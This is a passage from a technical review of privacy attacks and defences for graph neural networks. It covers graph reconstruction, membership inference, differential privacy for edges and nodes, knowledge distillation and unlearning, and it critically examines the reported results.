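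Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On Strengthening and Defending Graph Reconstruction Attack with Markov Chain Approximation*, narrowed the search by comparing more of the model's calculations. Their attack, MC-GRA, looks for an adjacency matrix $\hat A$ that maximises

$$\alpha_p I(H_A; H_{\hat A}) + \alpha_o I(\hat Y_A; \hat Y_{\hat A}) + \alpha_s I(Y; \hat Y_{\hat A}) - \alpha_c H(\hat A)$$

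$I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term compares the hidden vectors from the real graph with those from the guessed graph, the second compares the confidence scores from the two graphs, and the third compares the true labels with the scores from the guessed graph. The last term penalises uncertain guesses, such as an edge with a probability of 0.5. The $\alpha$ values set the weight of each term, and attackers leave out any term that needs information they don't have.

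Mutual information is too hard to calculate here, so the attacker uses simpler measures of dependence. The attacker also adds random noise to the features and edges during the search. Without this noise, the features alone might reproduce the model's hidden vectors so well that the search would reveal little about the edges.

The table gives the AUC for a two-layer GCN. The methods in the first two rows use no model. One compares nodes by their features, and the other averages the similarities of their features and labels.

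| Information used | Method | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Similarity | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| Features and labels | Average similarity | 0.849 | 0.907 |
| Features, labels and model weights | MC-GRA | 0.896 | 0.918 |
| All of these, plus hidden vectors and confidence scores | MC-GRA | 0.904 | 0.931 |

Most of the attack's success on these citation networks comes from information the attacker had before examining the model. On Cora, the model's weights raise the AUC by 0.047, and the hidden vectors and scores add another 0.008. The attack seems to weaken only slightly when the model has learned very little. A six-layer GraphSAGE classified 14.5% of Cora's papers correctly, about the same as random guessing among seven classes, yet the attack on it had an AUC of 0.865.

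Access to the model's outputs helps the attacker more when the nodes have no features. On a graph of US airports and the routes between them, comparing labels gave an AUC of 0.728, while MC-GRA reached 0.913 using the model's scores. More information did not always help MC-GRA, since its AUC fell to 0.870 when the attacker also had the hidden vectors and labels.

GraphMI did surprisingly poorly in the same study. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for their defence imply that GraphMI had an AUC of about 0.69 against an undefended GCN on Cora, lower than the AUC from comparing features alone. They were comparing GraphMI with their own method, so a better-tuned version might score higher.

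As with the pairwise attacks, a high AUC can still mean many false edges. If the attack's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, one for connected pairs and one for unconnected pairs, an attacker with an AUC of 0.905, MC-GRA's best on Cora, would report about 117,000 false edges while finding half of the real ones. MC-GRA may be much more accurate than this among its highest-scoring pairs, but without precision figures like those for MNEMON, it isn't clear that a white-box attacker can produce a more accurate graph than one who has only the embeddings.

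The attacker's information also limits what any search can recover. If two different graphs would give the attacker exactly the same information, no attack can determine which one is real. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues claimed that fully solving their optimisation problem would reach this limit. In *Beyond Homophily*, the 2026 extended version of the study, they more cautiously describe reaching it as an ideal that is rarely achieved, and point out that maximising the simpler measures is not the same as maximising information about the edges.

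### When connected nodes have different labels

*Beyond Homophily* extends the white-box attack to graphs where most edges join nodes with different labels. It first measured how well the similarity of different quantities reveals edges. Besides GCN, it used GPR-GNN, which can learn positive or negative weights for neighbours at different distances and so works better on such graphs. Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin are small networks of university web pages.

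| Graph | Edges joining the same label | AUC: features | GCN, hidden vectors | GCN, scores | GPR-GNN, hidden vectors | GPR-GNN, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81% | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.500 |
| Wisconsin | 19% | 0.626 | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.433 | 0.407 |
| Texas | 13% | 0.561 | 0.353 | 0.270 | 0.757 | 0.660 |
| Cornell | 9% | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.316 | 0.493 | 0.448 |

For the GCN on Texas and Cornell, the AUCs for hidden vectors and scores are well below 0.5, so an attacker who connected the most similar pages would do worse than one who guessed at random. The scores still leak a good deal of information about the edges. An AUC of 0.27 means that connected pages usually have less similar scores than unconnected ones, so an attacker who knew that linked pages tend to differ could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of 0.73.

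The AUC of exactly 0.500 for GPR-GNN's scores on Cora is also suspicious. Comparing the true labels gives an AUC of about 0.82, so the scores of any model that classifies Cora well should reveal edges too. Either the model failed to learn, or the calculation made almost all pairs look equally similar. Choosing GPR-GNN for privacy because of this figure would be unwise.

The new version of the attack, MC-GRA+, adds a preference for edges between nodes whose predicted labels differ. For nodes $u$ and $v$ with confidence scores $p_u$ and $p_v$, the preference is

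$$P_{uv} = 1 - \sum_j p_{uj}\,p_{vj}$$

If Ana's scores are (0.9, 0.1) and Ben's are (0.2, 0.8), the sum of the products of their scores is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the preference for an edge between them is 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. If Chloe's scores are (0.8, 0.2), the preference for an edge between Ana and Chloe is 0.26. The attack adds this preference to the objective of MC-GRA and searches as before.

Zhou and colleagues report that MC-GRA and MC-GRA+ improved on both GraphMI and simple averaging, with the largest relative gains on graphs whose edges tend to join nodes with different labels. The attacker still has to know, or guess correctly, that the graph has this property. On Cora, where edges tend to join nodes with the same label, assuming it would make the attack favour the wrong pairs.

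The model's predictions also have to be reasonably accurate, which is harder to achieve on these graphs. The paper includes a bound on how much information survives when the predictions contain errors. If there are $C$ equally common classes, and each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the predicted labels contain at most

$$\left(1-\frac{C}{C-1}\varepsilon\right)^2$$

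times as much information about the edges as the true labels do. With five classes and 40% of predictions wrong, this is 0.25, so at least three quarters of the information has gone. Real errors are less random, and real classes differ in size, so the exact figure would not carry over to Texas or Cornell.

### Generating graphs that look real

Keji and Dibbo's 2026 attacks use a generator, a model that produces new graphs. In one attack, the generator receives a graph and the label the target model predicts for it, and in the other, an embedding and a label. Only the first attack is black-box in the usual sense.

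A generator can produce convincing graphs without recovering anything from the training data. Suppose half of a company's training molecules contain one ring and half contain two. A generator that produces new molecules in the same proportions would match this statistic, even if the company had never used any of them. Scores that compare generated and real graphs as groups can only show that the generator has learned what such graphs are generally like. An attacker who trains the generator on graphs from a similar source already knows much of this.

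Comparing individual graphs would give stronger evidence. For each training graph, an experimenter could find the most similar generated graph, then do the same for graphs from the same source that the target model never trained on. If the generated graphs were no closer to the training graphs than to the others, the attack would have revealed nothing specific to the training data. A second generator, trained without the target's outputs, would show how much the attacker gained from querying the model.

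Owners may also leak edges by explaining their models' predictions, because a graph neural network's prediction for a node depends on its neighbours' features as well as its own. *ReconXF* (2025) reconstructs edges from published explanations of which features mattered for each node's prediction. Its attacker also has the nodes' features and labels, to which the owner has added noise for privacy.

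The main attacks differ as follows:

| Attack | Input | Access | Auxiliary data | Output | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product decoder | All node embeddings | Released embeddings | A separate graph from the same source | Edges among known nodes | AUC, average precision and accuracy |
| MNEMON | All node embeddings | Released embeddings, no queries | Public graphs, to estimate the number of edges | Edges among known nodes | Precision, recall and F1 over all pairs, plus graph statistics |
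| Graph-embedding decoder | One graph embedding | Released embedding and queries that return embeddings | Graphs from the same or a similar source | A small graph with similar statistics | Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel and similarity of statistics |
| GraphMI | Node features and labels | White-box | None | Edges among training nodes | AUC |
| MC-GRA and MC-GRA+ | Features if available, with labels, hidden vectors or scores | White-box | None | Edges among training nodes | AUC |
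| Keji and Dibbo's generators | A graph and its predicted label, or an embedding and a label | Queries that return labels or embeddings | Graphs for training the generator | New graphs | Similarity between groups of graphs |

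## Defences and what they can guarantee

A hospital that offers predictions from a graph neural network can try to protect its patients by altering the scores it returns or the graph the model uses. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against attackers who don't adapt to them, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, limits what any attacker can learn, but that limit is harder to achieve and check on a graph than on separate records.

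### Adding noise to the scores

The simplest defence adds a separate random number to each confidence score, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. The more classes a model has, the more noise this adds in total. Olatunji and colleagues proposed a version that needs fewer random numbers:

1. Shuffle the scores and divide them into two to four bins.
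2. Draw one random number per bin and add it to every score in that bin.
3. Put the scores back in their original order and release them.

They tested it on GCN, the most vulnerable of their four architectures, and measured the loss of utility as the share of nodes whose predicted class changes. On Citeseer, with 10% of predictions changed, the attack's AUC was 0.700 with binned noise and 0.852 with plain noise. Even the binned noise would be a poor trade-off for a hospital, because one patient in ten would get a different prediction and the attacker would still do much better than guessing. When the binned noise was too weak to change any predictions, the AUC was 0.846.

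Olatunji and colleagues wanted a defence whose noise an attacker could not infer from the released scores. Binned noise doesn't seem to achieve this. Suppose a model gives a member scores of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The defence adds −0.30 to the first, third and fourth scores, which share a bin, and +0.20 to the other three. The service then releases 0.60, 0.24, −0.27, −0.29, 0.21 and 0.21.

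The negative numbers show that the service has added noise. A confident model gives most classes a score near zero, so the two clusters of values, around −0.28 and 0.22, are roughly the two random numbers it added. If each bin holds three scores, the 0.60 must be in the same bin as the two negative values. Adding 0.29 gives 0.89, almost exactly the original top score. Separate noise on every score can't be removed this way, so it might protect members better against an attacker who knows the method.

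### Returning only the predicted class

A service can also withhold the scores and return only the predicted class. When He and colleagues did this for a GraphSAGE model trained on Cora-full, the classifier in their combined attack received only two predicted classes, one from each query, and the attack's accuracy fell from 0.767 to 0.537.

That attacker did not know the node's true class. An attacker who knows it can still label every correctly classified node a member, as described earlier, because this doesn't require confidence scores.

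*Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Node-Level Graph Neural Networks* describes a stronger attack for this situation. The attacker knows the node's true class, its features and its immediate neighbours, and has a shadow dataset. The attack tests how well the model's predictions survive changes to the query:

1. Query the model with the node's features alone, after setting a random share of them to the largest or smallest possible value. Record whether the prediction is still correct.
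2. Add the immediate neighbours, repeat those changes, and remove the node's edges one at a time. Record how often the model is right about the node and about its neighbours.
3. Combine these results with the node's true class and its number of neighbours, and give them to a classifier trained on a shadow model's answers.

In one test on a GCN, the most useful input was whether the model still classified the node correctly when the node kept all its edges but had all its features set to the minimum. Almost all the information in that query comes from the node's neighbours.

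Across four datasets and four architectures, the attack was right for 56% to 61% of nodes, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.67. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found between 2.6% and 6.5% of members. The paper's text gives that rate as 10%, but its table gives 1%, and at 10% these results would be worse than guessing. The target models already used several standard methods to limit overfitting, including dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

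For GCN on Pubmed, the label-only attack was right for 59.6% of nodes, while four earlier attacks that used the scores were right for 50.4% to 50.7%. Anyone who has the scores can read off the label, so labels can't reveal more than scores do, and the earlier attacks must have used the scores poorly. On Cora-ML, though, two of them reached 69% against GCN, compared with 61% for the label-only attack.

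A fairer baseline is an attacker who calls every correctly classified node a member. Based on the models' training and test accuracies, this attacker would be right for about 56% of nodes on average, compared with 59% for the label-only attack. The extra queries helped most on Pubmed and didn't help against GraphSAGE or GIN on Cora-ML. Withholding the scores therefore stops some attacks, but attackers can still exploit the model's higher accuracy on its training nodes. It also deprives doctors of probabilities they may need.

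### Changing the graph

Olatunji and colleagues also tried altering the queries. When someone submits a node with its neighbours, the service keeps at most three immediate neighbours, chosen at random, and discards the others. The trained model stays the same. The table gives the attack's AUC against GCN with each defence:

| Dataset | Labels changed | Plain noise | Binned noise | Dropped neighbours |
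|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10% | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| Citeseer | 10% | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.758 |
| Pubmed | 10% | 0.653 | 0.556 | 0.537 |
| Flickr | 0% | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.500 |
| Reddit | 0% | 0.830 | 0.814 | 0.500 |

On the two large graphs, dropping neighbours made the attack no better than guessing, without changing any predictions. The proposed explanation is that the attack tends to give a node and its neighbours the same membership label, and removing neighbours disrupts this pattern.

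An attacker can avoid this defence by sending 0-hop queries, which have no neighbours to drop. The defence could even increase leakage if the service discards every neighbour, because all queries then become 0-hop queries, which He and colleagues found leaked more.

The two results probably conflict because the attacker in Olatunji and colleagues' experiments did not adapt to the defence. On Reddit, the attack had a precision of 0.176 and a recall of 0.500. If these figures are averages over members and non-members, a classifier that gave every node the same answer could produce them. In that case, the classifier failed because the scores were unfamiliar, and an attacker who trained it on a shadow model with the same defence might recover much of the membership signal.

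Another option is to change the graph before training. He et al. added random edges to the training graph, because nodes with many edges tend to be harder to identify. On Citeseer, adding 20 random edges for every real citation raised the average number of edges per training paper from 0.7 to about 15 and lowered the accuracy of the combined attack from 0.801 to 0.660.

Adding random edges to the training graph damages the model's predictions. On LastFM, the same number of random edges reduced the target's accuracy from 81.9% to 73.3%, while the attack's accuracy fell from 0.687 to 0.584. Sending 0-hop queries doesn't avoid the defence, because the random edges change the model's weights, and the combined attack already included a 0-hop query. But the attacker's shadow model was trained on the original edges. An attacker who suspected the defence could add random edges to the shadow graph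 too, which would probably make the shadow model resemble the target more closely.

### Differential privacy for edges and nodes

A differentially private training procedure would have produced almost the same range of models if one piece of the data had been missing. Formally, a procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O]$$

for every set $O$ of possible models and every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit. The number $\varepsilon$ is called the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. Many methods use a slightly weaker version, which adds a very small constant to the right-hand side.

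An attacker trying to tell whether a model was trained on $D$ or $D'$ can't have a true positive rate above $e^{\varepsilon}$ times their false positive rate, or an advantage above $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the advantage is at most 0.46, and an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. With $\varepsilon = 4$, the limits are 0.96 and 5.5%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, these limits rule out almost nothing, although real attacks may do much worse than they allow.

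The guarantee also depends on whether it protects individual edges or nodes. The two graphs differ by one edge in edge-level privacy, and by one node, along with its features, label and all its edges, in node-level privacy. Edge-level privacy can conceal whether Ana met Ben, but not that Ana was in the data. For example, an ordinary neural network that ignores edges has perfect edge-level privacy, with $\varepsilon = 0$, but can still memorise every patient it trained on.

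Node-level privacy is harder to achieve because each node influences its neighbours. If Chloe from the earlier chain had been in the training graph, removing her would change her own scores, those of Ben and Dev, whom she met, and those of Ana, who is two edges away.

Private training usually starts with each record's gradient, the direction to move the weights that reduces that record's loss fastest. The owner caps the length of each gradient and adds noise to their sum. If records are separate, removing one person changes the sum by at most the cap. In a two-layer model that averages over neighbours, on a graph where nobody has more than 10 contacts, removing one person eliminates their own gradient and can alter those of up to 100 other people. Each altered gradient can change by up to twice the cap, so the sum can change by up to 201 times the cap. Removing one edge can alter at most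 20 gradients, which can change the sum by up to 40 times the cap. The noise has to grow in proportion, unless the owner limits each person's contacts during training, which discards real edges.

Khosla divides the existing methods into those that add noise to gradients, those that add it to the aggregated neighbour vectors, and those that release only a second model trained using the private one. GAP, which Sajadmanesh and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the aggregated vectors.

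In a simple form of this approach, the owner scales every node's vector to a length of at most 1, sums the vectors of each node's neighbours and adds random noise to each sum. Removing one edge then changes two sums by at most 1 each, for a combined change of at most $\sqrt{2}$. Removing a person with 100 contacts changes 100 sums, for a combined change of at most $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Hiding that person from their neighbours' sums therefore takes about seven times as much noise as hiding one edge. The person's own features and label need separate protection in the rest of the training.

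The noise affects some people more than others. If someone's 100 contacts all have similar vectors, their sum has a length of nearly 100, and moderate noise barely changes it. For someone with two contacts, the sum can't be longer than 2, and the same noise may obscure it. People with few contacts, whom several attacks identify most easily, would then gain least from the graph. Each further layer also needs its own noise and uses more of the privacy budget.

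### When an attack can't measure the privacy budget

An owner may claim a certain privacy budget and get the mathematics or the code wrong, so auditors check such claims by attacking the model. For independent records, a measured advantage $a$ implies that

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{1+a}{1-a}$$

An attack with an advantage of 0.46 would therefore disprove a claim that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, because it implies a value of about 1.

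Khosla argues that this calculation can fail on graphs because it assumes that members and non-members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other gives an equally likely set of data. In inductive training, a swap can produce an impossible dataset. Suppose Ben is linked to Ana and Chloe, and the training graph contains Ana, Ben and Dev, but not Chloe. The record of Ben's neighbourhood then lists only Ana. If Chloe took Dev's place, it would have to list Chloe too, so the old record could not belong to the new training set. Khosla proves that exchangeability can fail under both random and snowball sampling. In transductive training, where the graph is fixed and only the choice of labelled nodes varies, exchangeability holds if the owner chooses those nodes at random.

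An invented example shows how this could mislead an auditor. In a population of 1,000, half have many contacts and a 50% chance of being in the sample, while the rest have few contacts and a 10% chance. On average, the sample includes 250 well-connected people and 50 others, and leaves out 250 well-connected people and 450 others. An attacker who calls every well-connected person a member has a true positive rate of 83%, a false positive rate of 36% and an advantage of 0.48. The formula would imply an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.04, even for a model that returns only random noise and so has an $\varepsilon$ of zero.

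Khosla therefore concludes that an attack's measured advantage can't, in general, serve as a lower limit on a graph model's privacy budget. Differential privacy can still hold on graphs, but it is harder to check by attacking the model.

The formula still works if the owner includes each node independently with the same probability and the attacker's queries don't depend on who was included. Everyone else's membership then has the same distribution whether or not Ana is in the data, so the node-level guarantee still holds after averaging over everyone else's possible memberships. The formula can fail with snowball sampling. It can also fail when the attacker's query uses the exact edges from training, because those edges contain information about membership.

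An auditor can avoid the difficulty by testing the definition directly. They repeatedly train the model with and without one chosen person, keeping the rest of the training graph fixed, and check how well an attacker can tell the two groups of models apart. The result is valid however the owner sampled the graph, but the test requires many rounds of training for each person.

### Building the sampling into the guarantee

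Bayesian Membership Privacy, the definition by Yıldırım and Khosla that gives each node its own prior probability, includes the sampling in what it measures. It limits the odds of membership after the attacker has observed the model's output $w$:

$$e^{-\varepsilon_L} \le \frac{\Pr(\text{member} \mid w)}{\Pr(\text{non-member} \mid w)} \le e^{\varepsilon_R}$$

The limit must hold for every node and every possible output. If $\varepsilon_R$ is 2.2, no output can make an attacker more than 90% sure that a node was in the data. An owner who doesn't mind revealing non-membership can leave $\varepsilon_L$ unlimited. The definition assumes that the attacker knows the whole graph, all the features and labels, the sampling method and the training procedure, but not which nodes the owner sampled.

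Adding noise during training can't reduce $\varepsilon_R$ below the level set by the sampling. If a snowball sample has a 95% chance of including a given person, the odds of membership are already 19 to 1 before anyone queries the model, so $\varepsilon_R$ must be at least 2.94. The owner can protect that person further only by changing the sampling method.

Node-level differential privacy must hold even against an attacker who knows everyone else's membership. Yıldırım and Khosla consider this too strict for graphs, because such an attacker may be able to work out the last person's membership from the sampling method alone. Their definition instead averages over what the attacker doesn't know about the others, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has learned from another source which of Ana's contacts were in the study.

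The two approaches can work together. Yıldırım and Khosla prove that if the model's output is never more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for a member as for a non-member, then $\varepsilon_R$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the logarithm of the largest prior odds. Node-level differential privacy provides the limit on the output when sampling is independent. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and nobody had more than a 50% chance of being sampled, an attacker can never be more than 73% sure that someone was a member. This method does not work with snowball sampling, because people's memberships depend on one another. Yıldırım and Khosla leave designing training methods with their own guarantees to future work.

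For now, the definition is mainly useful for measuring leakage. In GCNs trained on a randomly sampled quarter of Cora, adding noise to the last layer reduced the median estimate of $\varepsilon_R$ from 5.4 to 3.2, which lowers the highest odds of membership from about 220 to 1 to about 25 to 1. Under snowball sampling, the estimate fell only from 6.1 (the 450 to 1 given earlier) to 4.7, or about 110 to 1. Even with noise, an attacker could be at least 96% sure about the most exposed papers. These estimates come from one kind of attack, so a stronger attack might reveal more leakage.

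### Publishing a student model instead

In knowledge distillation, an owner trains one model (the teacher) on private data, then trains a second (the student) to reproduce the teacher's scores. Some owners publish only the student. The student can be an ordinary neural network that uses no edges, which makes it faster and might seem to protect the people in the teacher's graph.

Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues, in *Unveiling Graph Copycats* (2026), found that student models can still expose the teacher's training nodes. In their harder test, the student trained on different nodes from the teacher, and the attacker could query only the student. The attack works like this:

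1. Train an auxiliary network on similar data, without a teacher.
2. For each node, subtract the highest logit among the wrong classes from the logit of the true class. Do this for both the student and the auxiliary network, and take the difference between the two results.
3. Train a third model to predict, from a node's features, a level that this difference would exceed for only 1% of non-members.
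4. Call the node a member if its difference exceeds that level.

The auxiliary network indicates how confident a model would otherwise be about the node, so any extra confidence in the student's output may come from the teacher. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack on Citeseer had a precision of 0.90. If the test had equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack found about 9% of the members. If only 1% of a population were members, an attack with the same true and false positive rates would have a precision of about 8%.

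When the teacher and student were trained on the same nodes, a related attack reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97 on the citation networks with a GCN teacher. This is weaker evidence against distillation, because the student could have memorised those nodes itself. Agbaje and colleagues also report that the AUC on Cora fell from 0.96 to 0.13 without the auxiliary network. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.87, so the student's scores alone still revealed a great deal, although the paper treats the drop as a near-total loss of signal.

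The best way to check whether the leakage comes from the teacher is to train a student without one. According to Agbaje and colleagues, such students generally leaked least, and students trained on a mixture of true labels and the teacher's scores often leaked most. However, they define the mixing weight one way in their formula and the opposite way in their discussion, so it isn't certain which students had no teacher.

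Adding a little Laplace noise to the student's inputs barely affected the attack, and adding more made the student less accurate. The private methods that Khosla lists under distillation also withhold the teacher, but their privacy guarantee comes from randomness in how the teacher labels the student's data, and withholding the teacher doesn't provide one by itself.

### Deleting people from a trained model

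A patient may ask a hospital to remove their data from a model it has already trained. Unlearning methods do this either by retraining the model from scratch without that patient's data or by adjusting the existing weights, which is approximate but takes less computation.

Full retraining removes the person's influence from the new model, but it can reveal who asked to be deleted. Suppose the model gave Ana's correct class a score of 0.95 before the deletion and 0.60 afterwards, while most other people's scores hardly changed. An attacker who saved the old scores can guess that Ana was in the data and that the hospital has removed her. *GraphToxin* (2025) tested an attack that looks for such changes and found that its AUC was consistently higher against full retraining than against approximate methods.

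The approximate unlearning methods often kept membership inference close to guessing on Cora and on the Amazon-Photo graph, but the same models remained vulnerable to an attack that reconstructs the deleted part of the graph. A hospital that tested only for membership inference would have missed this vulnerability. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes an attack that tries to recover removed edges from the model after unlearning.

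*Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) reports better results for its own method, which changes the embeddings of deleted and remaining nodes by similar amounts. An attacker who looked for the nodes that changed most did little better than guessing. But this test covers only attackers who compare the model before and after the deletion.

In *Imprint of the Forgotten*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack the unlearned model without needing the model from before unlearning. Their attacker learns what a model's outputs typically look like for deleted data and how these differ from its outputs for data it never trained on. Ordinary membership attacks look for signs of overfitting, which unlearning may have removed. The attack worked on four real-world datasets and revealed weaknesses in current unlearning methods.

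Full retraining should prevent these attacks, because the deleted data isn't used to compute the new weights. It can't protect against someone who already has the old model's confidence scores.
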